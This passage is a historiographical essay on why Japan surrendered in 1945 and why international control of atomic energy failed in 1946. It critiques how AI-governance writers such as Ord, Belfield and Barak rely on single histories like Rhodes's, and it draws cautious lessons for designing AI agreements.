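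Hasegawa's reading offers much less support for trying to win by having a better weapon. In his account, Japan's leaders were prepared to lose city after city as long as they thought they had a way out, and they surrendered when the Soviet attack closed it. If so, compelling a rival would require removing its alternatives, which may depend on what other countries do. Cook (2011), in *Why Japan Surrendered*, considers what this means for nuclear deterrence. If destroying two cities didn't make Japan surrender, the main example of nuclear weapons forcing a government to give in is a poor one. Richard Rhodes, whose history of the bomb Barak relied on, told Cook that he had changed his mind because of Hasegawa.

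In the middle-ground reading, the bomb hastened the surrender of a country that had already lost. That supports the claim that a new weapon can speed up a surrender, but it provides little evidence about whether one could defeat a rival that still had other options.

The days after Hiroshima also show how hard it can be to threaten someone with a weapon they don't understand. The Japanese army first doubted that the bomb was atomic. Then Kawabe and the navy's chief of staff, Soemu Toyoda, reasoned that the Americans couldn't have many more. They were nearly right, because a third bomb would not have been ready until after the middle of August. Anami's guess of a hundred was far too high, but it made the threat more frightening than the real American stockpile would have.

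## Why did international control of atomic energy fail?

In the summer of 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, fewer than twenty of them, and offered to give them up on certain conditions. The Soviet Union rejected the conditions and tested its own bomb three years later. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Historians know fairly well who proposed what in 1946, but they disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any offer the United States could have made.

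### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The American plan began as a technical study. In January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, the chairman, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical firms. After seven weeks the consultants set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

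The consultants started out looking for a good system of inspection but decided that inspection couldn't work by itself, because making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps. Inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with its uranium. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would check the staff as well as the instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and the consultants doubted that such people would want a job looking for bad faith.

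So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the uranium mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers or running small research reactors. Nobody would need to ask why a country had opened a uranium mine, because any mine outside the Authority would be illegal. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs and some time to respond.

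The report didn't mention penalties. According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, the consultants who wrote the report did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. They also left the timetable to negotiation. The United States could go on making bombs after the Authority started work, and would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan collapsed halfway. The consultants thought the timetable might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but treated that as separate from whether the plan would work.

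### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His speech of June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added penalties for five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to running a dangerous plant without a licence. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Baruch argued that there would be too little time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

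The official history calls enforcement Baruch's one major change to the consultants' report. Zaidi and Dafoe list others, including a larger role for private companies in mining and an early survey of Soviet uranium. But the survey was hardly a new idea, since the consultants had already called control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake", and both plans covered uranium worldwide. Several features that critics dislike in the Baruch Plan were already in the consultants' report, which they usually prefer.

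Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the Gromyko Plan, a three-page text titled *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946).

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work? | An international authority | An international authority, with more room for private mining | National governments |
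| What happens first? | The authority takes control of uranium | The authority surveys uranium and takes control of it | Countries ban the bomb |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | Late, on a date to be negotiated | Once control and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators? | Not stated | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

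### How the talks ended

Gromyko played down inspection throughout the summer. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report of July 31, quotes him telling a private meeting that no inspection could guarantee peace. He also denied that the Soviet Union wanted only national governments to punish violations, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions, which the Soviet Union could have vetoed.

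On October 12 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the delegation's "passive defense" made it look opposed to any kind of verification. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to trace the result. At the end of October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On November 7 Molotov, who was in New York facing American criticism on this point, suggested adding permanent control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. Stalin approved two days later.

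The Soviet Union had now accepted inspection in principle but had not said what inspectors could see. Meanwhile, Baruch was bringing the talks to a vote. On December 5 he submitted his terms for the commission's final report, and he won the vote at the end of the month. But the Soviet Union had abstained, and everybody knew it could veto the plan in the Security Council.

The talks continued for nearly three more years with little progress. Wu (1972) gives the chronology in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly asked it to keep trying, but the talks stopped in November 1949, soon after the world learned of the Soviet bomb.

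### Who would go first?

Most of the argument was about the order of stages. Gromyko wanted the ban first and the details of control afterwards. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he said that control made no sense until countries had decided on its purpose, which could only be to enforce a ban. His best argument, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), was that governments had already banned poison gas. A full system of atomic control would take years to design, so he saw no reason to leave the bomb legal in the meantime.

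But the ban on gas was a much smaller commitment than the one Gromyko proposed. Summerscales points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical weapons but not owning them. Countries could sign it and keep their gas in case another country cheated. Gromyko was asking the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

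The order of steps the United States proposed was just as bad for the Soviet Union. In July 1946 Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards. These were the Americans' ignorance of how far Soviet atomic research had got and of how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The American cards were a stock of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would show both of its cards at the start, and the United States would then decide whether to continue.

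Wallace was right about the imbalance, and the Soviet bargaining chips were probably worth more than he thought. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb, partly because they assumed that it lacked good uranium. An honest survey might have revealed their mistake while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that solid information about Soviet progress might have given them an occasion to do so.

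The United States had already moved away from a more flexible timetable by the time Baruch spoke. In December 1945 a State Department committee drafted a plan that let the two countries start one stage before they had finished the previous one. Byrnes took the plan to Moscow, where he left out key passages on stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. But the resolution that created the United Nations commission required each stage to be completed successfully before the next began.

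### Inspection, the veto and denatured fuel

Inspection was a harder problem than timing. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, the United States would have needed inspectors all over the country. They would have found the mines, factories and laboratories, which American bombers could then have targeted. They might also have weakened a government that depended on keeping its people away from foreigners. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Stalin like a threat to his survival.

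International ownership was supposed to get around this difficulty, but it made the plan harder for the Soviets to accept, because foreign managers would have run their mines and reactors. Gromyko called the American plan an international trust that American monopolies would control, and Skobel'tsyn privately expected the same. The charge was more than propaganda, because the United States and its allies had a large majority at the United Nations and most of the world's atomic engineers.

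Compared with this, the veto was a minor matter. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of any Security Council vote. Baruch told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to trade that demand for something more useful. But Gromyko could also have reasoned that the Soviet Union would lose little by giving up a veto that offered no real protection. Without the veto, a hostile majority could have declared the Soviet Union a criminal, and Gromyko's refusal to give it up suggests that Moscow cared about more than physical safety.

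The plan also relied on denaturing, which was less effective than the public believed. Denaturing meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but could not easily make a bomb. The consultants hoped this would leave about half of atomic power open to governments and companies. When newspapers took denaturing for a complete solution, twelve Manhattan Project experts, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They said a country would probably need one to three years to build plants that could undo the process and to make a significant number of bombs. They added that if such plants might already exist in secret, it would be unwise to count on even one year.

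Zaidi and Dafoe go further and say that denaturing is technically impossible. That is roughly right for plutonium but too strong for uranium, because a country that wants a bomb from low-enriched fuel still has to enrich it further. The Soviets objected to other things, so the limits of denaturing can't explain why the plan failed in 1946, though they might have caused a crisis later if the Authority had begun handing out plutonium fuel.

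### Could any agreement have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe give the fullest version of a structural reading, in which the situation ruled out agreement. Only the United States had the bomb, so any timetable for international control would have left one side exposed, and any inspection that satisfied the Americans would have endangered the Soviet Union. Later history gives this reading some support. The two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when both had thousands of nuclear weapons and could count each other's launchers by satellite, without sending inspectors.

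The structural reading is convincing for the complete plans of 1946 but less so for smaller bargains, which nobody tried. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs for a year in return for limited inspections of Soviet mines. This would have fallen far short of international control, but neither of the two structural problems clearly rules it out.

Other historians blame the American terms or doubt that the American government wanted an agreement at all. In a 1974 article, *The Quest for Security*, Barton Bernstein argued that the United States wanted to keep its advantage throughout the transition while the Soviet Union took the early risks. In 1982, Larry Gerber connected the plan to a wider American effort to shape the postwar world, which makes Baruch's vanity less important. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* has much of the evidence on Baruch himself. Baruch appointed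 friends who knew little about atomic energy, and he and his team lost interest in international control once the Soviet Union rejected their preferred terms.

There is good evidence that American leaders were half-hearted about international control. Many officials thought the bomb was the only thing protecting Western Europe, because American troops were going home. They also expected their monopoly to last. General Groves compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with a car. The United States exploded two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up on agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's staff wanted to make sure the Soviet Union got the blame.

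None of this proves that better terms would have succeeded. Lilienthal and Oppenheimer seem to have been sincere, but their plan would still have let the United States keep making bombs while foreigners surveyed Soviet uranium. Summerscales says that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the plan, but that doesn't show they would have accepted foreign control of their mines. Oppenheimer criticized his government's handling of the talks and thought it should have approached Soviet leaders directly, but he still wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal to cooperate was "a most essential part of a true answer".

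The third group of historians think that Stalin would have refused whatever the United States offered. Holloway points out that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that he wasn't much afraid of the bomb or of an arms race, and saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to get American secrets. He also didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that he was already close to having a bomb, but in 1946 he wasn't. Soviet scientists struggled with their first experimental reactor for most of that year, and their first bomb test was almost three years away.

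Gromyko is the most important witness for this reading. Forty years later, he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb and, in the next sentence, that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either. Historians tend to quote this as proof that Stalin's mind was closed. But the two sentences together could also mean that Stalin refused because he was sure the United States would never disarm, and that he might have acted differently if it had. Gromyko was also far from Moscow in 1946, and the quotation comes from a 2009 biography by his son.

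### Where the readings overlap

These explanations are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. Bernstein criticised American terms, but he also concluded that neither country would take the risks the other required, which is close to the structural reading. Craig and Radchenko are as sceptical of American motives as of Stalin's. Wu blames the United States for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs, but accepts that the Cold War made agreement very hard.

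Historians disagree mainly about what would have happened under other conditions. If American terms were the problem, a more generous offer could have worked with Stalin in power. If Stalin was the problem, the offer the United States made might have done better with a different Soviet leader. If the causes were structural, neither change would have been enough.

There are very few Soviet documents to help here. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that when he began writing about the Soviet Union he had only official statements, some "very opaque military literature" and whatever the American government released. Bernstein and Gerber published before Soviet archives opened, so they could show in detail that the American offer was bad for Moscow but could not find out what Stalin said about it in private.

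The collection that Radchenko later obtained from Stalin's personal papers has eleven documents on the subject, ten from the last three months of 1946 and one from 1948. They show Stalin and Molotov taking great care over wording. Nearly all are about what the Soviet delegation should say in New York, and none shows Stalin considering what he would accept in return for giving up the bomb. This makes Molotov's move on inspection in November hard to interpret. Holloway takes it as an attempt to make the Soviet alternative look coherent, which fits its timing, just after American criticism. A historian who thought that Stalin was open to a bargain could call the same cable a first concession that Baruch ignored.

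Stalin would probably have refused any full system of international control in 1946. His bomb programme was expensive and urgent, and nothing in the available documents suggests that he considered trading it away. But the documents are too limited to show that he would have refused every smaller arrangement, and the United States never offered him one.

### Was the failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined. They think clearer policy and better negotiators would probably not have saved international control, and that only "very radically different historical circumstances" could have done so. They then list some:

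- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries have fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia.
- They have equal military power, both nuclear and conventional.
- Their leaders care far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

The suggestion on this list that Stalin's death in 1945 could have changed the outcome is hard to reconcile with the claim that the failure was overdetermined. If it was, removing one cause should leave the result unchanged, and his death would seem to be a single change. Zaidi and Dafoe could answer that it would have removed several causes together, since Stalin personally decided on the bomb, on inspectors and on how hard to push in Eastern Europe. But then those causes were not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves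 call the factors "interrelated" and trace some of the confusion and weak support back to the structural obstacles.

How discouraging this failure is depends partly on whether its causes were related. If an agreement fails for five unrelated reasons, a later negotiator has to fix all five, but if four of the reasons result from the fifth, fixing that one may be enough. A long list of obstacles can make related causes look unrelated.

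The historian Vladislav Zubok raised the possibility that Stalin's death would have been enough to make international control achievable, but he says only that Stalin's successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course". After Stalin died in March 1953, they were more accommodating on borders than on nuclear weapons. They helped end the Korean War within months and agreed to leave Austria in 1955, but they also tested a hydrogen bomb and, according to Summerscales, went on resisting inspections by Western countries.

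The comparison isn't exact, because the leaders of 1953 inherited a working weapon and those of 1945 would have had only a programme. But Beria already ran that programme and would have been a strong candidate for power. Stalin's death would also not have removed the obstacles posed by Congress, American generals, and a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the end. It would probably have improved the chances of an agreement without making one likely. If so, Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict is more convincing than the first item on their list.

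Haydn Belfield's argument about the race with Germany suggests another possibility. If the Manhattan Project had never happened and the first bomb had come a decade later, Stalin would have been dead. The United States would have had no monopoly during the worst years of the early Cold War, and it and the Soviet Union might have built the bomb at about the same time. This scenario is more promising than Stalin's death alone because it would have changed several of the conditions on Zaidi and Dafoe's list at once.

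This counterfactual also requires the first bomb to arrive almost eight years late, towards the upper end of any reasonable estimate. A determined Soviet programme might have built one first, while Stalin was still alive, which would have given him the monopoly. Without Hiroshima, there would also have been less reason to attempt international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think that radical plans got a hearing in 1946 because people had seen what the bomb could do and had just lived through a terrible war. By 1955 the memory of the war would have faded, and nobody would have seen a city destroyed by an atomic bomb. So if the bomb had come later, the Soviet government might have been more reasonable, but the public might have been much less frightened.

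Both counterfactuals are guesses about leaders who never had to make the decision. They give some reason to doubt that international control was bound to fail no matter when the bomb appeared, but little reason to think that Baruch, Acheson or Gromyko could have avoided failure in 1946.

### Did international control fail?

Governments later adopted parts of what the United Nations commission had discussed. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened four years later. Summerscales calls it a weaker version of the Authority in the American plans. The Authority would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants, while the IAEA inspects plants owned by others. Lilienthal's consultants thought inspection could never work on its own.

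By then international ownership of uranium mines had become less practical. In 1946 experts thought that good uranium ore was rare and came from a few known mines, such as Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, but by the 1950s geologists had found much more. An authority set up in 1947 to monopolise uranium would have had to take over a rapidly growing number of mines, so even an agreed plan might have broken down within a decade.

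The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further than the IAEA. Most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections to verify that they hadn't. The five that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate about disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty, partly because it required so little of them. They had been unable to agree on inspecting each other in 1946, but were happy to have the IAEA inspect other countries.

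Whether all this counts as success depends on the goal. The plans of 1946 were meant to prevent an arms race and remove the bomb from national armies, and they failed at both. The later system has done fairly well at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons, since nine have them more than eighty years after Hiroshima. Its record is still mixed, because India and Pakistan both used civilian nuclear help to develop a bomb. Summerscales writes that the treaty made such programmes legitimate, but neither country has joined it, and it recognises only the five earlier nuclear powers.

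The history doesn't support the claim that countries can't control a dangerous technology together. It suggests that the leading powers find it much easier to agree on rules for others than for themselves. Reaching agreement also took more than twenty years, during which they built tens of thousands of weapons.

### What each reading recommends

Each group of historians would give quite different advice to someone designing an agreement today. If the structural reading is right, diplomats couldn't get far until engineers had developed ways to check compliance that reveal little else. The designer should also prefer small steps that both sides take together, and expect more success when the two sides are about equally strong. Changing the negotiators or improving the draft would help only a little.

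If American terms were the main reason international control failed, the country leading in AI has to give up something valuable early. It should pause its programme when it asks others to open theirs, and avoid public fights over symbols like the veto. It should also choose negotiators who want an agreement, even if others would be more popular at home. RAND's advice that AI proposals shouldn't lock in one country's lead comes from this view of the Baruch Plan.

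If Stalin would always have refused, generous terms would have been wasted on him, and he would have used any technical information he received to speed up his bomb. In that case, the designer of an AI agreement should find out early whether the other government wants any agreement at all. If it doesn't, it is better to build an agreement that is useful among willing countries alone and that a later government can join. The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew in roughly this way. France and China, for example, did not join the treaty until 1992.

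The sharpest conflict is over early concessions, which are essential if control failed because of American terms and dangerous if it failed because of Stalin. The United States could have reduced that danger by making a small concession, such as pausing bomb production for six months. *Pravda*, which published the first detailed Soviet attack on the Baruch Plan, had asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. American factories were producing so few in 1946 that the pause would have meant only a handful fewer bombs, and production could have resumed if the Soviet Union offered nothing in return. Truman never tried this, so historians still have to guess how Stalin would have responded.

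## What goes wrong when a strategist relies on one account?

Anyone who reads only one historian on Hiroshima or the Baruch Plan will get a clear answer, and little sense that other historians would give a different one. Suppose a strategist believes that governments with a decisive technological lead use it to intimidate their rivals, and tests this against the events of 1945. In Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy*, the strategist reads that Truman put off the Potsdam conference until the bomb was ready, and concludes that the belief holds. But Alperovitz stressed the events he did because he thought diplomacy explained the bombing. In Leon Sigal's book, the strategist would have found a good deal about General Groves protecting his project and much less about Stalin.

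In *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, the political scientist Ian Lustick (1996) describes a form of selection bias that arises when researchers choose among historians' accounts. Selection bias usually means choosing cases in a way that favours one answer, but Lustick argues that a researcher can choose the right case and still choose a slanted description of it. Social scientists use historians' books as raw data, but the books differ in their implicit theories as well as their facts, and a historian's theory affects what he or she thinks is worth reporting. Researchers are also more attracted to accounts that fit the ideas they started with. They can, without anyone being dishonest, end up testing a theory on facts that a historian selected with much the same theory in mind.

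In 1991 the sociologist John Goldthorpe complained that historical sociologists were free to play "pick-and-mix" in history's sweetshop. *The Problem of History Revisited*, a later essay by the political scientist Jørgen Møller, borrows his phrase. Møller thinks social scientists run a higher risk of confirmation bias than historians do, because they usually study the past to test one particular argument. The risk is probably higher still for AI strategists, who look to the past for advice about AI and often give the history only a few pages of a paper.

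### Lustick's four remedies

Lustick thinks social scientists can still use historians' books responsibly if they study the patterns in what historians have written, instead of treating one book as a direct record of the past. He suggests four ways of doing this.

A strategist can openly pick one school of historians and stay with it. One who thinks that organisations usually drive policy could follow Sigal on Hiroshima, but would then have to explain the Baruch Plan through the interests of Baruch's staff, the army and the State Department. They couldn't combine Alperovitz's account of Truman's motives with Stimson's account of the alternatives to the bomb. The analysis would still be biased, but readers who reject the school could see which conclusions they should reject with it.

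Another remedy is to explain why historians disagree. Herbert Feis wrote before Truman's diary notes became public. Barton Bernstein and Larry Gerber wrote about the Baruch Plan before the Soviet archives opened. For each account, a strategist would need to ask what its author could have read and what people were arguing about at the time. If a reading is common only among historians who lacked certain documents, that is a reason to trust it less. Lustick sees another advantage in studying historians' accounts: researchers can have more observations than variables. For Hiroshima this seems optimistic, because so many accounts go back to the same few diaries and cables.

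Researchers can also limit themselves to claims that rival schools accept. Richard Frank and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa disagree about what ended the war with Japan, but neither thinks that a promise to keep the emperor would have guaranteed a quick surrender in July 1945. A strategist can use that claim with some confidence. But agreement counts for much less when the rivals share a source. Feis and the revisionists both took their forecast of an early surrender from the Strategic Bombing Survey. So researchers need to follow the footnotes back far enough to see whether the two sides reached their conclusion independently.

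The easiest of the four is to state publicly which accounts one has used, which one has set aside, and why. For an AI paper this might take a paragraph. *The Problem of History Revisited* similarly recommends that when historians have no clear consensus, which Møller considers normal, an author should explain why one interpretation is better than the others.

### What the AI writers read

Toby Ord's report on the development of the bomb has 126 footnotes, and 66 of them cite Richard Rhodes. They refer to two of his books, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) and *Dark Sun* (1995), which is about the hydrogen bomb and Soviet spying. The next most cited source, the official history of the American programme, appears in nine footnotes, and a paper by Horst Kant on the German programme appears in seven.

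These citations are unevenly spread. None of the twelve footnotes in Ord's section on the money and labour the bomb required cites Rhodes, but all seven in his section on deciding how to use the bomb do. J. Samuel Walker, who has surveyed the dispute over that decision, has remarked that Rhodes treated it only briefly. Ord therefore relies most on Rhodes for a subject that was a small part of Rhodes's book. Ord's references include nothing by Alperovitz, Bernstein, Sherwin, Frank or Hasegawa.

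Ord does acknowledge some disagreement. He says there is "some room for dispute" about exactly when Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and he discusses whether the physicist Ernest Rutherford really believed that atomic power was "moonshine". But these questions matter much less than why the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

Ord also makes mistakes that he would probably have caught by checking a second account. He writes that Szilard's petition never reached Truman because it went through James Byrnes, "the soon-to-be secretary of state", who opposed it. Byrnes had taken office two weeks before the date on the petition, which went through Groves's organisation to Stimson's office. Szilard had been to see Byrnes in May, and Ord may have merged the two episodes. Ord also calls it unclear whether the Soviet Union would have attacked Japan if the United States had not dropped the bomb.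 Stalin had promised the attack at Yalta in February 1945, and in July he gave Truman a date. The bomb may have led him to attack a few days earlier. Neither of Ord's statements has a footnote, so the errors shouldn't be attributed to Rhodes.

Haydn Belfield's essay on races that turned out to be illusions rests mainly on *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. In the late 1950s Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American air force, so he is a good witness to the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Belfield also quotes him on why Szilard worked on the atomic bomb, but Ellsberg was still a schoolboy in 1944. This does little harm, because historians broadly agree that Szilard feared a German bomb.

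Boaz Barak drew his lessons from *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* alone. Belfield and Ord also relied on it, so when the three agree on a fact, their agreement is little more evidence than one citation. Yet they draw surprisingly different lessons. Barak concludes that the bomb was inevitable and that pauses achieve little. Belfield concludes that mistaken scientists may have brought it forward by a decade, and Ord that single individuals may have moved the date by a year or more. It seems that readers can select different evidence from the same book. Barak noticed the physicists in six countries who had the same idea, Belfield noticed their fear of Hitler, and Ord noticed the people who got things done.

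Ord's lesson about individuals comes closest to the circle that Lustick describes. Ord recommends reading a history such as Rhodes's to appreciate how much depended on what particular people did. Rhodes tells the story through the lives of those people, so his readers will probably conclude that individuals mattered, while readers of Sigal might conclude that organisations did. Ord concedes that his list of influential people is "presumably biased" towards those whose actions were easier to observe, but he doesn't ask whether his choice of book made this worse.

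Ord does have some evidence that depends less on how Rhodes tells the story. Several countries faced the same problems, so he can compare them. For example, Britain's programme moved quickly on the theory while the American one stalled under Lyman Briggs's committee.

Zaidi and Dafoe used a much wider range of sources to study the Baruch Plan. Their reference list runs to about ten pages and includes David Holloway's recent article on Stalin's cables, and Zaidi had already published historical work on earlier proposals for the international control of aviation. They still tell readers to start with one book, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, which they call "the single most detailed and reliable source", and they don't explain there why they rank it above the others. Herken wrote about American policy, and the edition they cite dates from 1988, before historians had access to Soviet archives,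 so his book is a better guide to Baruch than to Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless blamed the structure of the situation more than the American negotiators, which is not the reading that Herken's evidence on Baruch most favours.

Alex Wellerstein has warned that writers go on citing works of the 1980s and 1990s without checking whether their claims hold up. Once a claim has appeared in a well-known book, later authors cite the book, other authors cite them, and the claim looks better supported each time, although nobody has gone back to the documents. Even a familiar passage can go decades without being reexamined. Wellerstein's own argument about what Truman knew, which not everyone will accept, came from rereading a diary entry that historians had been quoting for over forty years.

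### Did Niels Bohr convince Roosevelt?

In 1944 Niels Bohr wanted the Western Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. In Ord's account, Bohr wrote a document setting out his views, had it delivered to Roosevelt and "convinced the President of his ideas". Roosevelt then sent him to persuade Churchill, who turned him down. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, think Bohr had little effect, except to make himself look like a security risk.

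Their dates conflict with Ord's story. Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944, wrote his proposals in July, and saw Roosevelt in August. Roosevelt could not have read the proposals, agreed with them and then sent Bohr to meet Churchill, because that meeting took place two months before Bohr wrote them.

Ord's version has some basis, though. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who knew both men, had raised the subject with Roosevelt early in 1944. According to Frankfurter, Roosevelt said the problem worried him to death, and agreed that Bohr could tell people in London that the president wanted to explore safeguards. So Bohr went to London believing he had Roosevelt's encouragement. But the evidence for what Roosevelt said is Frankfurter's memory of a private conversation, and wanting to explore safeguards is much less than accepting Bohr's plan.

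The best evidence of what Roosevelt decided is the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, a short agreement that he and Churchill initialled in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in New York State. In the first of its three paragraphs, they rejected the suggestion that they should tell the world about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement on its control. They added that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". In the second, they agreed to keep working together on atomic energy after the war. In the third, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

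Roosevelt initialled the aide-mémoire about three weeks after a friendly meeting with Bohr. He may have liked Bohr's idea and then given way to Churchill, or he may have been pleasant to a famous visitor without ever meaning to act. He was well known for letting people think he agreed with them. We can't tell from the aide-mémoire which it was, but it does show that Ord's "convinced" is too strong. Rhodes describes the Hyde Park agreement in his book, so the problem is Ord's summary rather than his source. Someone who had also read a history of international control, which would start with Bohr's failure, would have been less likely to leave the agreement out.

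Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict is right about 1944 but perhaps too harsh for the years after. Bohr's ideas influenced Robert Oppenheimer, who did much of the thinking behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

A strategist would take different advice from the two versions. If Bohr won over one leader and only the other stood in his way, a respected AI researcher with a good plan should try to meet the head of government. The aide-mémoire suggests that such a meeting can go very well and achieve nothing, so the researcher should ask for a small commitment that would be awkward to reverse and find allies among the officials who will still be there afterward.

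Vannevar Bush and James Conant had that position in 1944 because they helped run the atomic programme. They wrote their own memo in favour of international control the same month that Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal. The memo didn't change policy at once either, but nobody ordered an investigation of them, and both men later sat on the Acheson committee.

### Was unconditional surrender a slip of the tongue?

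Ord's second story has larger consequences. He writes that the word "unconditional" entered the Allied demands only because of "a verbal mistake made by Roosevelt" while reading a joint statement in a live broadcast in January 1943. Churchill then repeated it to avoid a public disagreement. Ord concludes that the bomb was needed to avoid an invasion only because of an error that people were too proud to correct.

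Roosevelt himself is the source of this account. In a passage from Rhodes that Ord quotes, Roosevelt recalled thinking of General Ulysses Grant's old nickname, "and the next thing I knew I had said it". The story is easy to trust because he is admitting to his own mistake.

The published records of the Casablanca conference, where Roosevelt made the statement, contradict him. On January 7, 1943, before he left Washington, he told his military chiefs that he planned to talk to Churchill about assuring Stalin that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. On January 18, at Casablanca, Churchill proposed a public statement that the Allies would fight on until Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally. He then consulted his cabinet in London, which wanted to add Italy. The notes Roosevelt prepared for the press on January 24 apply the phrase to all three countries. He was also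 speaking to a group of reporters, not in a live broadcast, and they had to hold the news until he and Churchill had left.

Churchill misremembered too. In 1949 he told the House of Commons that he had first heard the phrase from Roosevelt at the press conference, and he had to correct himself after looking at his papers. Both men had forgotten discussing the policy beforehand.

A small part of the story may be true. The two governments left the phrase out of their official communiqué, and Churchill seems to have been surprised when Roosevelt announced it that day. So Roosevelt may have improvised the timing, but he chose the policy deliberately. He didn't want Germans to be able to say again, as many had after 1918, that their army had never really lost. He also wanted to assure Stalin that the Western Allies would not make a separate peace. The Allies restated the demand on Japan in writing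 in the Cairo Declaration at the end of 1943, and Truman repeated it in his first speech to Congress as president.

Ord's conclusion would be doubtful even if Roosevelt had misspoken. It assumes that Japan would have surrendered on somewhat softer terms, which Frank disputes with good evidence from the Japanese foreign minister's cables.

The advice changes a fair amount depending on which account is right. If the demand began as a slip, leaders should check their words and be willing to admit mistakes, and correcting the error in 1943 would have caused little more than embarrassment. If it was deliberate policy, Roosevelt made the commitment for sensible reasons, mostly with Germany in mind, and it was still in force two years later against Japan, which had an emperor. Dropping it would have meant explaining the change to allies, to Congress and to voters who supported it. In that case,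 a government about to make a public promise on AI should worry less about slips and more about promises that are reasonable at first but may not remain so. It could set a date for reviewing the promise, or say at the start which later circumstances would justify changing it.

Both stories support a broader argument in Ord's report, that individuals dramatically affected the development and use of the bomb. He lists sixteen of the most influential people. Churchill is on the list only for dismissing Bohr's plan and for repeating the demand for unconditional surrender. Two of Roosevelt's three entries concern the same events. Truman's one entry is that he decided to use the bomb, which Sigal and Wellerstein doubt. The entries for scientists, managers and spies, such as Mark Oliphant and Klaus Fuchs, have better support.

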